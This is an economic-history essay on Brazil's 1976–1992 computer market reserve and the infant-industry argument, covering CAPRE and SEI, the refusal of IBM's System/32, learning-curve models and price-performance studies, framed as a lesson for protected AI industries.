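# Brazil's Computer Market Reserve and What It Implies for Protected AI Industries

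## What the market reserve was and how it worked

From the mid-1970s until the early 1990s, Brazil reserved its market for small computers for Brazilian-owned companies. Under this policy, known as the *reserva de mercado*, or market reserve, only nationally owned firms could make or sell the reserved products in the country, whatever a foreign firm offered to invest. The reserve applied to informatics, the Brazilian policy term for computers, peripherals such as printers and terminals, software and related electronics. From 1976, officials built the reserve by using their control over import licences, and Congress made it law in October 1984. In October 1991, after a US trade complaint and a wider opening to imports that began in 1990, Congress voted to end it. The last import controls lapsed on 29 October 1992.

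The reserve was infant-industry protection, in which a government shelters an industry, expecting it to learn to compete without shelter. Whether closing the market produced computer makers that could compete matters again because several governments now protect or subsidise national makers of chips and models for artificial intelligence (AI). Whether Brazil's experience is a guide for those governments depends partly on which parts of its market Brazil closed, and to whom.

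### From import licences to industrial policy

In 1970 Brazil had no computer maker of its own. Foreign companies, chiefly the American firms IBM and Burroughs, imported machines and assembled some locally. The sociologist Peter Evans, in *Informática, a metamorfose da dependência* (1986), reports that computer imports rose about 600% between 1969 and 1974. By then they cost some $100 million a year and ranked third among Brazil's manufactured imports, after aircraft and crawler tractors. The oil crisis had put the balance of payments in a critical state, and the foreign trade council, Concex, wanted somebody to ration computer purchases.

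It picked CAPRE, a commission of the Planning Ministry. The government had set up CAPRE in April 1972 to keep a register of the country's computers, advise federal agencies on what to buy and coordinate training. On 3 December 1975 Concex ruled that anyone who wanted to import a computer, a peripheral or the parts for one needed CAPRE's consent first. The government was restricting imports of every kind that year, through compulsory deposits and rules on foreign financing, but only computer buyers faced an outright veto, as Silvia Helena, who had covered the subject for the newspaper *Jornal do Brasil*, points out in her 1979 history, *A indústria de computadores*.

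The veto gave CAPRE more power than Concex had intended. Nobody could build a computer in Brazil without imported parts, so by approving the parts CAPRE also decided who could open a factory. Evans explains that CAPRE's staff could therefore protect a Brazilian manufacturer from both imports and competing plants inside the country. At first, manufacturers could get around this control because they held general licences that fixed the total value of their imports without listing the parts. IBM was rumoured to have used these licences to assemble a few machines of a kind that CAPRE opposed. In the second half of 1976, CAPRE began to demand itemised lists.

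A decree of February 1976 also gave CAPRE the task of drafting a national informatics policy. On 15 July its council, made up of ministry representatives, recommended that policy for minicomputers, microcomputers, their peripherals, terminals and data-transmission equipment should aim for an industry with full control of technology and decisions within Brazil. (Minicomputers were mid-sized business machines. Microcomputers, then barely on the market, were the later desktop machines built around a single processor chip.) This recommendation was the original form of the reserve. CAPRE's staff could use their licensing power freely only as long as no case became controversial enough to involve the ministers.

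### The coalition behind the policy

CAPRE's senior staff were mostly engineers who believed, for professional as well as patriotic reasons, that Brazil should have its own computer industry. By the late 1960s Brazilian universities were training electronics engineers for whom the obvious job was selling computers for IBM. Those who stayed in the universities could build prototypes, but no company would turn them into products. In *Generations of Scientists and Engineers*, the historian Erick Langer describes one such machine, the *Patinho Feio* ("ugly duckling"), which a laboratory at the University of São Paulo showed to officials in July 1972. It had four kilobytes of memory and was accidentally unplugged during the demonstration, but it still won the laboratory a contract for a larger scientific computer, the G-10. By early 1976 two G-10 prototypes were running, but nobody had settled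 who would manufacture the computer.

The contract came from the navy and the national development bank, BNDE. The navy had bought six British frigates that ran on computers from the British firm Ferranti, and it feared that nobody would service them in a war. A group of officials at the bank wanted Brazilian industry to make more of its own inputs across many sectors, and the bank had money to lend for that purpose. In February 1971 the government formed a joint working group of the navy and the Planning Ministry to build a prototype for naval use.

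The working group proposed a joint venture in which the state, a Brazilian company and a foreign company would each hold a third, rather than a market closed to foreign capital. Hewlett-Packard would not accept a minority stake, and Digital Equipment Corporation raised difficulties over transferring its technology. Ferranti agreed because it had a customer it wanted to keep. The venture, Cobra, was founded in July 1974. In the first half of 1976 it spent 16.8 million cruzeiros and had no revenue from sales. Engineers inside and outside the government concluded that foreign partners would always hold back the most important knowledge, and at their seminars they began to call for purely national ownership.

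Brazilian business was largely missing from this coalition. More than 60 private companies declined to invest in Cobra, and Evans finds that Brazilian capitalists cared more about cheaper access to foreign technology than about subsidies for making their own. Officials and engineers created the protection before there was an industry to lobby for it. The security services, which later became the policy's guardians, also got involved late.

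### The refusal of IBM's System/32

In the first half of 1976, IBM announced that it would build a small business computer, the System/32, in Brazil. It advertised the machine to small and medium-sized firms and by early 1977 had found about 400 interested customers. When CAPRE objected, IBM's directors took their case to President Ernesto Geisel. Evans grants that the offer looked good, since the machine was proven and inexpensive and would be made in Brazil, and that a reasonable nationalist might have counted it as a success in replacing imports.

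CAPRE needed a stronger legal basis for refusing computer projects. In January 1977, the government's Economic Development Council provided one by setting five criteria for them. The council favoured firms that would use Brazilian engineers to design new products, could increase the share of Brazilian parts, would not concentrate the market, had Brazilian shareholders, and promised a better balance of foreign exchange.

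In its written opinion, which Helena quotes at length, CAPRE found that IBM's project met none of them. IBM had claimed to be training 400 local suppliers, but when asked for a list, it named 96, of which nine were in a training programme. IBM's sales plan projected sales of 375 machines in 1977, or 93% of the 402 that CAPRE expected the market to take. The plan showed that share falling to 7% by 1981, which CAPRE took as a sign that IBM meant to bring in another machine it had not declared.

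The foreign exchange case for refusal was weaker. CAPRE calculated that the System/32 would cost Brazil $528,000 more than it earned over five years, but that a larger machine in the same proposal would earn the country $14.8 million. CAPRE could show a substantial deficit only by counting the payments of IBM's entire Brazilian business. The import crisis had given CAPRE its power, but the refusal rested on who would control the technology.

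The ministers thought it would be politically unwise to veto IBM outright, so CAPRE invited proposals from anyone who wanted to make minicomputers. It received fifteen. Seven came from Brazilian firms, most of which planned to license a foreign design, two from partnerships between Brazilian and foreign companies, and six from foreign companies alone. IBM offered to pass some component technology to universities, and Burroughs offered a joint venture in integrated circuits. These offers had some value because components were the weakest part of the Brazilian plan, but both firms insisted on full ownership of their computer business. In the last days of 1977 CAPRE chose three Brazilian bidders, all with licensed designs: Sharp (a Brazilian company despite its name) with technology from Logabax of France, Edisa with Fujitsu's and Labo with Nixdorf's. They joined Cobra, which had licensed a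 machine from the American firm Sycor.

### SEI and the law of 1984

A change of president led to a new agency taking over the policy from CAPRE. In early 1979 a team from the national intelligence service, the foreign ministry and the national research council interviewed people across the field and reported that Brazil had no informatics policy. The foreign ministry's member of the team complained in the press that CAPRE had allowed the multinationals too much freedom. According to the science ministry, MCTIC, a decree of 8 October 1979 created the Special Secretariat for Informatics (SEI). SEI answered to the National Security Council and kept only seven of CAPRE's roughly 40 staff. The security services saw information technology as a strategic asset and distrusted the engineers who had been running the policy. Evans nevertheless finds that SEI came to adopt the engineers' position and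 defended it more aggressively than CAPRE had.

Until 1984, the market reserve rested on decrees and resolutions that a new government could withdraw. Law 7.232, of 29 October 1984, wrote it into statute. The law limited SEI's control over imports to eight years but set no end date for its power to approve or reject computer manufacturing projects. It also created a council to advise the president on informatics policy, and the Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 90.754, de 27 de dezembro de 1984* (1984) organised the council two months later.

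The definition of a national company was the most important part. *Os debates parlamentares das políticas nacionais de informática (1984, 1991, 2001)* (Cukierman and Alves, 2011) sets out its three tests. Residents of Brazil or public bodies had to have the power to appoint and direct the firm's management. They had to have the power to develop, acquire and transfer its technology. They also had to own all of the voting capital and at least 70% of the total capital. The 1991 law that ended the reserve required 51% of the votes.

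Congress passed the 1984 bill in about four months, after 261 proposed amendments and evidence from 18 invited speakers. Supporters argued that Brazilian firms needed time before they could face foreign competition. Clodovaldo Pavan, president of the country's main scientific society, called informatics a means of preserving national sovereignty. Edson Fregni, who spoke for the computer manufacturers, said the industry was doing very well, while Senator Roberto Campos held the opposite view. Firmino Freitas of the electrical and electronics industry association warned of technological isolation. Luís Eulálio Vidigal, head of the São Paulo industrial federation, said foreign firms passed on production and management methods as well as product technology, disputing the charge that they taught Brazil nothing. Many members of Congress also objected to how much power the bill gave SEI and the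 president.

In hindsight, the debate neglected personal computers and software. Members took the minicomputer as their model in the year Apple launched the Macintosh, and by "users" they meant companies and government offices. Only two articles covered software, and one of them merely left the subject to later laws, although Eduardo Guy of the data-processing companies' association had told the committee that software was more strategic than hardware.

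The press carried a similar dispute. *Os diferentes posicionamentos críticos diante das ações necessárias para impulsionar a indústria* (Borges and Espanhol, 2026) collects statements by business leaders from 1978 to 1984. In 1984 the industrial federation of Rio Grande do Sul credited the policy with 42 new firms and 5,000 direct jobs in that state. Amador Aguiar, former president of the bank Bradesco, said that Brazil now made equipment similar to the world's best, including IBM's. Helmut Vervuert, president of Siemens in Brazil, replied in effect that the reserve would cut the country off from new technology. Fernando Salles of the American minicomputer maker Data General accepted a temporary reserve but complained of high prices, outdated machines and profits too small to pay for research.

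Nearly all of these witnesses had a stake in the policy. Data General and Siemens wanted to sell in Brazil. Aguiar spoke as a satisfied customer, but Bradesco had also invested in Cobra. The most telling criticism may be an earlier one from Paulo Busnardo, who ran the state of Paraná's data-processing company and supported the reserve. In 1980 he warned that the reserve's cost to users was pricing small and medium-sized firms, the main customers for minicomputers, out of the market.

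### What the reserve covered

The market reserve began with the list of July 1976 and grew. Its most valuable part, microcomputers, was included partly by accident. The 1976 resolution named them, so Langer's phrase "completely by accident" goes slightly too far, but officials were thinking of minicomputers. Nobody at CAPRE could have known that world sales of microcomputers would grow sixtyfold between 1975 and 1982. Langer notes that Brazilian entrepreneurs could enter this market with little capital because the essential technology came in chips that anyone could buy.

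The 1984 law defined informatics so broadly that members of Congress joked that dolls with electronic circuits would qualify for protection. Eiras (2025), in *A reserva de mercado e o nascimento da indústria de microinformática*, confirms that a wide variety of electronic devices ended up on the protected list.

Mainframes, the large central computers used by banks and ministries, stayed outside the reserve. IBM and Burroughs were already making them in Brazil and continued to do so. The exception was large. IBM's Brazilian sales were about $250 million in 1976, without a single minicomputer installed, and according to SEI's figures the two largest classes of machine still accounted for nearly 60% of the country's installed computing capacity in 1984. For a time import control even helped IBM. Helena shows that users who could not import a machine of the right size tended to buy what was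 available in Brazil, which was often a bigger IBM model. Between 1977 and 1978 the stock of large computers grew by 36% and that of minicomputers by 13%.

The boundary between the two territories was hard to maintain because each year the same money bought a more powerful machine. A foreign model just above the line could soon take customers from the Brazilian models below it. In November 1978 CAPRE approved the two largest of five mid-sized computers that IBM wanted to build, and in May 1979 it rejected the other three. In August 1980 SEI allowed one small machine each from Hewlett-Packard and IBM, and a note printed with Helena's article described this as the virtual end of the reserve. That was premature, since Evans, writing six years later, names the 4341, which cost far more than the local minicomputers, as the smallest computer IBM had permission to make in Brazil.

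### How it differed from other kinds of protection

Brazil already protected its manufacturers through the "law of similars". An importer could ask the government to waive the duty on foreign equipment, but lost the waiver, and often the import licence too, if a factory in Brazil made something comparable in price and quality. The rule was part of the general law on import duty, which the Presidência da República's *Decreto-Lei nº 37, de 18 de novembro de 1966* (1966) had rewritten.

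The market reserve went further than the law of similars in two respects. The law protected a product only once somebody in Brazil was making it, whereas CAPRE closed the minicomputer market before Brazil had a minicomputer industry. The law also applied regardless of who owned the factory, so it would have protected IBM if IBM had built the System/32 in São Paulo.

The same test, what IBM could still have done, separates the reserve from the usual instruments of trade and industrial policy.

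| Instrument | What the government does | What IBM could still have done with a minicomputer |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff | Taxes imports | Import and pay the tax, or build in Brazil and avoid it |
| Quota | Limits the number of imports | Import up to the limit, or build in Brazil |
| Subsidy | Pays national firms | Import or build freely, against cheaper rivals |
| Local-content rule | Requires a minimum share of Brazilian parts | Build in Brazil with enough Brazilian parts |
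| Procurement preference | Favours national firms in state purchases | Sell to private customers |
| Market reserve | Excludes foreign-owned firms from the product | License a design to a Brazilian firm |

In 1979 Sansão Woiler, president of the computer users' society Sucesu, argued for replacing the reserve with higher import duties. Under a duty, a company that badly needs a better machine can still import one at a known extra cost, which limits how much more a local manufacturer can charge for an equivalent. Under the reserve, only competition among Brazilian firms limited what they could charge.

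Brazil combined the reserve with other policies. The development bank financed Cobra, the research council and CAPRE together promised to buy the first nine G-10 computers, and the share of Brazilian parts was one of the five criteria of 1977. This makes it hard to attribute the industry's later performance to the reserve alone.

### National ownership, national production and national design

IBM's offer also showed that the phrase "national industry" was ambiguous. The System/32 would have been Brazilian in the sense that Brazilian workers assembled it, but the company and the design would have been American. The Edisa machine that CAPRE preferred came from a Brazilian company and factory, but Fujitsu designed it. Only a few early machines, such as the G-10, combined national ownership, production and design, and even they used imported components.

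The engineers cared most about designing computers in Brazil. In March 1976, participants in a seminar on technology transfer asked the government to distinguish in law between goods that came out of Brazilian research and goods only manufactured in Brazil, and to give special protection to the former. In its opinion on the System/32, CAPRE explained why design mattered. IBM had assembled magnetic tape units in Brazil for years. When it stopped, for reasons of its own outside Brazil, the country went back to importing them because nobody there had learned how to design one.

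The government based its rules on ownership, on the theory that Brazilian owners, unlike a foreign head office, would have reason to employ Brazilian designers. Evans's figures offer evidence for that part of the argument. In 1983, national firms employed 1,353 graduates in research and development, 34% of all their graduates, while foreign subsidiaries employed 121, or 4%. Evans estimates that about 1,200 of these jobs would not have existed if foreign companies had held the whole market. Research jobs do not guarantee competitive products, however. The minicomputer makers, who had licensed their designs in 1977 intending to move on to their own, needed a new round of foreign licences in 1984.

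The 1984 law did little to close that gap. Its technological test was whether Brazilians had the power to develop or acquire technology, so a firm that bought every design abroad could pass. Helena had warned in 1979 that owners who feared the government might drop the reserve would hesitate to spend on their own designs. Without good Brazilian designs, the reserve would become harder to defend, and owners would have more reason to hesitate. She wrote that the comfortable course was to move slowly and keep open the option of buying the next machine from abroad.

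## What protection must achieve to repay its cost

Supporters of the 1984 law asked Congress to give Brazilian computer firms time. The infant-industry argument sets out what has to happen in that time for protection to repay its cost to the country. Alexander Hamilton and Friedrich List made the argument famous. *When and how should infant industries be protected?* (Melitz 2005) notes that economists have generally accepted it for two centuries, although critics have overturned parts of the reasoning. The argument has four premises: costs fall as producers gain experience, private investors will not pay for that experience, the government can tell which industry deserves help, and it will withdraw the help later.

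### The premises and their critics

Chip-making is the standard example of an industry whose costs fall with experience. Early in a chip's life, as much as 90% of output can be defective, and Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, report that practice can bring that share below 10%. Critics object that firms learn little from production alone. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the savings to deliberate work on yields and costs, so a protected firm that neglects this work could produce for years without cutting its costs much. Defenders of protection can reply that engineers need a running factory before they have anything to improve. Protection therefore gives firms a chance to learn, but they still need a reason to do the work.

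The premise about private investors is harder to defend. A firm that expects large profits later can accept losses now, and if nobody will finance those losses, investors may have judged the business a bad one. The usual reply is that a firm that pays to learn something gets only part of the benefit, because engineers change jobs and rivals copy. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024) gives the example of early French cotton mills, many of which laid out their factory floors badly. Later mills copied the layouts that worked and avoided the cost of finding them. More than 60 Brazilian companies declined to invest in Cobra. They may have feared this kind of copying, or they may have expected computers to lose money in Brazil, and this argument would have justified public support only if the reason was fear of copying.

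Juhász and colleagues argue that a government can back some failures, as any investor does, provided it stops supporting them. They are answering critics who say that governments know too little about where markets fail and that firms will lobby for help they do not deserve. The US Department of Energy guaranteed loans to Solyndra, a solar-cell maker that collapsed, and to Tesla, which grew. Dropping failures in time takes clear benchmarks and close monitoring. Brazil's five criteria of 1977 included no price or performance targets for computer makers.

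Withdrawing protection is difficult because the protected industry has owners and employees who would lose if protection ended. A firm that expects an extension also has less reason to cut costs. Governments can set an end date or attach conditions, as South Korea did when it tied support to exports. Brazil's 1984 law set an end date only for the import controls. Fear of an early end can also do harm, as Silvia Helena had warned, so firms must believe that protection will last until the deadline and then end.

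### The Mill and Bastable tests

John Stuart Mill accepted protection in 1848 on condition that it was temporary and that the industry could then survive without it. Economists call this the Mill test. Charles Francis Bastable later added that survival was not enough, because the industry also had to repay what the country had spent on raising it. If protection begins in year 0 and ends in year T, an industry passes the Bastable test when

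Σ (from t = T onwards) B(t) / (1 + r)^t  >  Σ (from t = 0 to T − 1) C(t) / (1 + r)^t

Here C(t) is the cost of protection in year t, and B(t) is the gain in a later year compared with continuing to import. The discount rate, r, gives distant gains less weight than immediate costs.

Suppose protection costs $100 million a year for eight years and the discount rate is 10%. To repay that cost, the industry must yield about $114 million a year forever once protection ends. If a new technology eliminates its advantage after five years of gains, the required yield rises to about $302 million a year. An industry can therefore pass Mill's test by learning to survive without protection, yet fail Bastable's because its gains are too small or too brief to repay the cost.

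For computers, buyers bear much of C(t), because they pay more, settle for a weaker machine, or go without. C(t) includes the losses of the small firms that Paulo Busnardo saw being priced out of the minicomputer market in 1980, although those losses appear in no computer maker's accounts. B(t) can include gains outside the industry. For example, a bank or a telephone company may still benefit from engineers trained by a computer maker that later fails. A government can also count technological autonomy as a gain, but it then has to decide how much autonomy is worth each year.

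### A learning curve with a moving frontier

The simplest learning curve is

c(Q) = c₀ · Q^(−b)

where Q is the number of units a producer has made so far, c₀ is the cost of the first unit and b measures how quickly costs fall. Each doubling of Q cuts the unit cost by 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, each doubling saves about 20%.

Melitz uses a more general curve, in which learning stops once the industry matures, and assumes that foreign costs are constant, so a domestic producer that keeps learning may catch up. But foreign computers were getting cheaper every year. According to Baldwin and Krugman (1986), in *Market Access and International Competition*, the real price of a unit of computing capacity fell 99% between 1974 and 1984, or about 37% a year. If foreign cost starts at f₀ and falls at a yearly rate g, it is f₀ · (1 − g)^t in year t. The domestic industry reaches parity only when its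 own cost, c₀ · Q(t)^(−b), has fallen to that level.

The figures below are invented. Domestic cost starts at twice the foreign cost, and foreign cost falls 20% a year.

| Year | Foreign cost | Domestic cost, falling 25% a year | Domestic cost, falling 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | 41.0 | 63.3 | 81.9 |
| 8 | 16.8 | 20.0 | 33.6 |
| 11 | 8.6 | 8.4 | 17.2 |

If domestic cost falls 25% a year, the industry reaches parity in about 10.7 years. A government that opened the market after eight years would expose an industry whose costs were still 19% above its rivals', even though it had been cutting them faster. If domestic cost falls 20% a year, the industry never reaches parity. It cuts its costs by five-sixths in eight years, but its rivals cut theirs at the same rate, so the percentage gap stays the same.

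On this curve, a firm that saves 20% per doubling of cumulative output, and has no other source of improvement, must double that output every year to match the 20% annual fall in foreign costs. To cut costs 25% a year, it must multiply cumulative output by about 2.4 every year, or more than a thousandfold in eight years. If a firm makes the same number of machines each year, its cumulative output doubles only three times between the end of its first year and the end of its eighth. Over that period its costs fall 49% while foreign costs fall 79%, so a machine that began at twice the foreign cost ends at nearly five times.

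Brazilian computer makers bought chips abroad and licensed foreign designs, so they were not quite in this position. Their costs also fell when foreign chips got cheaper, without any learning of their own. That would have helped them keep up on price, but it did little for the engineers' aim of designing computers in Brazil.

### Why economists prefer a subsidy and governments close the market

Most economists who accept the infant-industry argument would still advise against a closed market. If the country lacks knowledge, the government can pay for research or training directly. A closed market funds them only indirectly, by raising prices and letting the owners decide whether to spend the extra revenue on engineers, spend it on another foreign licence or keep it. Every user also has to pay the higher prices. With a production subsidy, a domestic firm can sell at the foreign price, and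 buyers bear the cost only as taxpayers. A research subsidy also avoids raising prices, and it pays for the activity the government wants more of.

Melitz works out the best production subsidy for an industry in which firms learn from one another. This subsidy equals the present value of the learning that one more unit creates, and it never exceeds the gap between the current cost and the cost the industry will reach when mature. If a machine costs $1,500 to make now and will eventually cost $1,000, the subsidy should not exceed $500 per machine and should fall to zero as the gap closes. A government that could adjust its policy freely would use no tariff or quota, and it should not subsidise the industry either if the industry learns too little or too slowly to repay the cost.

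Governments have practical reasons to restrict imports rather than subsidise an industry. A subsidy needs tax revenue, and raising taxes does its own damage. Juhász and colleagues count roughly 18,000 industrial policy measures worldwide from 2010 to 2022, about three-quarters of them in the richest fifth of countries, and suggest that tight budgets are one reason poorer countries use fewer. For Brazil in the mid-1970s, refusing an import licence cost the treasury nothing and saved scarce dollars. Import restrictions are also politically attractive because their cost is harder to see. Opponents can find a subsidy in the budget and vote against it, but the cost of a closed market is spread over thousands of computer purchases, and few buyers know what they would have paid in an open one.

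Melitz also offers a better argument for import limits. To reduce a tariff or subsidy at the right pace, officials must know how fast the industry is learning and overcome any lobby the policy has created. A quota needs less management because customers want fewer imports as domestic goods become cheaper, so a fixed limit gives less protection over time. Melitz finds that when such adjustments are difficult, a quota is almost always better than a tariff and sometimes better than a subsidy.

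This defence does not carry over easily to the market reserve. In Melitz's model, foreign costs are constant and some imports always continue, so buyers never lose access to the foreign product. When foreign costs fall, a closed market can become more protective each year. In the hypothetical case of the firm with steady output, a tariff would have to rise from 100% to nearly 390% in seven years to match the closed market, where protection increases without any official deciding to raise it.

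### When a closed home market leads to exports

In 1984 the economist Paul Krugman described a case in which shutting out imports turns an industry into an exporter. In this case, a few large firms compete in several countries, and each firm's costs fall as its output rises. One government closes its market to foreign firms. The protected firm sells more at home, moves down its learning curve and can then charge less abroad. Its foreign rivals, having lost a market, produce less, and their costs rise. They then lose more sales to the protected firm, which lowers its costs further.

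Baldwin and Krugman tested this idea on 16K chips, which stored about 16,000 bits each and were the first memory chips that Japan exported on a large scale. American firms had 88% of their home market and 72% of sales in third countries, but only about 13% of the Japanese market. Because shipping cost very little and different firms' chips were almost interchangeable, Baldwin and Krugman took the low Japanese figure as a sign that the market was closed in practice, whether by the government or by Japanese electronics companies that bought from each other.

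They then built a model of the industry with six equal American firms and three equal Japanese ones, and adjusted it until it reproduced the prices and market shares of 1978 to 1983. At equal output, the Japanese firms' costs would have been about 6% higher than the American firms'. To match the low American share in Japan, they had to include a barrier equivalent to a 26% tariff.

When Baldwin and Krugman simulated the market without the barrier, no Japanese firm entered the industry. A seventh American firm entered instead, and the average price in Japan fell from $1.47 to $1.37. Protection had therefore created the Japanese exporters, yet Japan was about 6% better off without them, counting both the gains of chip buyers and the profits of chip makers. The protected firms had earned no excess profit to offset the higher price. In a third simulation, both countries closed their markets and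 both lost, with prices rising more in Japan, the smaller market.

The paper urges caution about these results. To explain how so many firms survived, its model has to assume much weaker competition than standard models imply. The paper also treats the 16K chip in isolation, although firms may have accepted losses on it to prepare for the next one. It does not measure benefits to other Japanese industries, and these could reverse its conclusion about welfare.

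Even if the simulation is right, its conditions are hard to meet. The Japanese firms started only slightly behind, and their home market was large enough to affect both their own costs and their foreign rivals' costs. If Brazil's four approved minicomputer makers had equally split the market that CAPRE expected in 1977, each would have sold about 100 machines a year, and losing that whole market would hardly have raised IBM's costs. Leahy (1993) adds that if each extra unit costs more to make than the last, higher sales at home reduce exports unless protection also leads the firm to invest more in research or capacity. Protection is more likely to raise exports in the long run than in the short run.

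### How much chip makers learn, and from whom

Irwin and Klenow later measured the learning that Baldwin and Krugman had assumed. They used data on quarterly shipments by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of memory chips. Firms do not publish their costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares. On average, costs fell about 20% with each doubling of experience. Japanese firms, which many Americans believed learned faster, were no different from the rest.

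The 20% average is fairly robust, but the individual estimates are less so. Allowing costs to fall with time as well as with output reduces the average to 18% and the estimate for one generation, the one-megabit chip, to about 1%. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* also finds smaller learning effects in memory chips after accounting for firms that make several products. A company that assembles computers from purchased chips probably has fewer manufacturing steps to perfect than a chip factory, so the 20% figure may overstate how much Brazil's computer makers learned.

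For trade policy, it matters more who benefits from the learning. Irwin and Klenow found that a firm learned about three times as much from a unit of its own output as from a unit made by another firm. This weakens the case for public money, since firms already have a strong reason to invest in lessons they can keep. The learning that did spread to other firms reached foreign firms as easily as domestic ones, so Irwin and Klenow conclude that a country subsidising its chip makers is partly paying for an international public good. Melitz instead assumes that knowledge spreads freely among a country's own firms and never crosses the border, which is the most favourable assumption for protection.

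They also found that experience with one generation of chips helped with the next in only two cases out of seven. Seven new firms joined the market for 64K chips, while five established firms left. Product cycles lasted three to five years, so any lead a government bought would soon have expired. Brazil's minicomputer makers had a similar problem when they had to license foreign designs again in 1984.

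More recent data support the learning rate but complicate the rest of the argument. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) studies chips other than memory, using 17,089 survey responses from 2004 to 2019 by companies that design chips and pay factories to make them. The estimated saving per doubling is 4.5% if a factory learns only from its own output of the same technology. It rises to 12.4% if experience with one technology also helps with others, and to 22.3% if factories also learn from abroad.

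The higher figures rest on chip prices. Countries that began making a type of chip late charged less from the start than the pioneers had, and the authors attribute part of that discount to lessons learned abroad. They concede that early subsidies could produce the same pattern in China, but they see it in every late-starting country in their data. A factory learned about seven times as much from a unit of its own output as from a unit made abroad, but foreign output was so large that foreign experience probably contributed more in total.

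Goldberg and colleagues give governments more reason for support than Irwin and Klenow did, because they found that experience carried over between technologies. They also report that every successful latecomer they know of used aggressive industrial policy in its early years. But they found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. That technology came through foreign investment, joint research, licences and the recruitment of engineers, and its owners could withhold it. Brazil's reserve allowed technology to come in through licences but not through foreign-owned factories.

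### Evidence from other industries

Juhász and colleagues use a simple model to show that comparing the performance of protected industries with that of others is a poor way to judge industrial policy. Economists once made such comparisons and usually found that protected industries performed worse. That result would be expected whether a government was rewarding its friends or directing help to the industries where markets fail most. Because subsidies are costly, even the second kind of government will offset only part of each market failure, so the industries that receive the most help will still lag. A comparison of Brazil's computer makers with its unprotected industries would have the same problem.

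Newer studies look for protection that arose for reasons outside the protected industries. Napoleon's blockade of Britain from 1806 to 1813 sheltered some French regions from British cotton yarn more than others. The more sheltered regions expanded mechanised spinning and kept their advantage after the blockade ended. In North America, sheltered shipyards moved from wooden to metal ships in the late nineteenth century, but there is little sign that they became competitive in world markets, which Mill's test requires. South Korea's drive into heavy and chemical industries in the 1970s had the best results of the three. The targeted industries raised output and productivity, and the firms that bought from them also gained.

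Juhász and colleagues consider the South Korean case almost certainly exceptional. They cite a study of steel policies across many countries, which found that the export performance of steel-using industries got worse in developing countries. Protecting computers could do similar harm, because they are also an input to other industries. Their survey is more favourable to industrial policy than older research was, but the policies it describes mostly differ from Brazil's. Subsidies and export measures make up almost 90% of recent interventions, and import tariffs less than 1.2%.

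The new firms, jobs and sales that Brazilians cited in 1984 could not show that the reserve was succeeding, because closing a large enough market produces all three even if the firms never catch up. To pass Mill's test, the industry had to cut its costs faster than foreign costs fell, for long enough to close the gap. To pass Bastable's, it then had to earn back what computer users had lost. Economists cannot determine from theory how fast Brazilian costs fell, how much of the learning reached other firms or what technological autonomy was worth. The value of autonomy is a matter of political judgement, and knowledge that spreads to other firms is hard to trace. Prices are easier to measure, since economists can compare what machines of equal power cost in Brazil and abroad each year.

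## Measurements of price and performance

Computer prices are harder to compare between countries than steel prices because computers keep changing. Two machines sold three years apart at the same price may differ fourfold in memory. *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry* (Luzio and Greenstein, 1995) accounted for this by estimating what buyers paid for each feature of a microcomputer. It found that Brazilian machines improved rapidly, but more slowly than foreign ones. Brazil typically trailed the best price-performance abroad by three to five years, and protection cost close to 20% of what Brazilians spent on domestic microcomputers.

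A trade textbook by Feenstra and Taylor and a report on infant industries by USAID, the US government's aid agency, both rely on this study for their verdicts on Brazil. But some of the study's figures are inconsistent with each other, and the Brazilian economist Paulo Tigre found a much smaller price gap at the end of the 1980s.

### How the comparison works

The study used computer price lists printed in the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* from October 1984 to July 1992. In a working paper with the same title, Luzio and Greenstein (1993) count 513 models by Brazilian manufacturers and 2,461 observations, although their regression tables show 2,567. The average machine cost about $3,890 at the official exchange rate and had 667 kilobytes of memory and a nine-megabyte hard disk. About 77% of the observations were of IBM clones, machines built to run the IBM PC's software, and 12% were of Apple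 clones.

A hedonic regression splits each price into amounts for the machine's features and an amount for the date. In simplified form, the equation is

ln P = a + b₁ · ln(memory) + b₂ · ln(disk + 1) + … + d(t) + e

P is the price, and each b measures how strongly a feature raises it. The term d(t) takes a separate value for every quarter, and e is the part of the price that the other terms do not account for. The full equation also has terms for the processor, the monitor, the type of maker and the age of the computer model.

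A computer finds the values that best fit all the prices at once. The value for memory was 0.361, so doubling a machine's memory multiplied its price by 2^0.361, an increase of about 28%. The term d(t) measures how the price of a machine with unchanged features moved. It was 0 in the last quarter of 1984 and −0.524 in the last quarter of 1987. Since e^(−0.524) is about 0.59, the same machine cost about 41% less in dollars after three years.

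For American prices, Luzio and Greenstein used a similar equation that Berndt and Griliches (1993), in *Price Indexes for Microcomputers*, had fitted to 1,265 prices from 1982 to 1988. They estimated what a machine with the average features of a Brazilian computer in 1984 would have cost in each country. The American price was 53.4% of the Brazilian one, so a Brazilian buyer paid about 87% more. They then used the estimated price changes in each country to extend the comparison to later years.

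Berndt and Griliches's American equation included clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, but the Brazilian equation in the working paper did not. Between 1984 and 1988 the average speed of new American models rose from 5.2 to 14.8 megahertz, an improvement worth about 39% of the price under the American equation. If Brazilian machines sped up as much, the Brazilian index missed some of that improvement, but not all of it, because faster machines also tended to have more memory and better processors. The American price data bias the comparison in the opposite direction. About 72% of the prices were manufacturers' list prices, and discount sellers charged about 25% less for comparable machines, so the benchmark overstates what many Americans paid.

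### The lag behind the United States

Luzio and Greenstein measured the price-performance lag by finding the earlier date when a given machine cost as much in the United States as it did in Brazil. In their working paper, Brazil's price-performance in 1985 matches that of the United States in mid-1981. By 1990 the lag exceeded five years, and it shrank to about four after the market began to open.

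Brazilian computer prices fell quickly from 1984 to 1990, but more slowly than American prices, so Brazil was not catching up. Adjusted for quality, they fell 4.6% a quarter in dollars, or about 17% a year, and 6.6% a quarter in Brazilian currency after inflation, or about 24% a year. Berndt and Griliches found that American prices fell about 28% a year from 1982 to 1988, and *Econometric Estimates of Prices Indexes for Personal Computers in the 1990s*, by Berndt, Griliches and Rappaport, put the rate at about 30% for 1989 to 1992.

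The regression uses prices rather than production costs, so it measures what customers got for their money but may understate what Brazilian firms learned. A sheltered manufacturer can learn to build computers more cheaply and keep the savings as profit.

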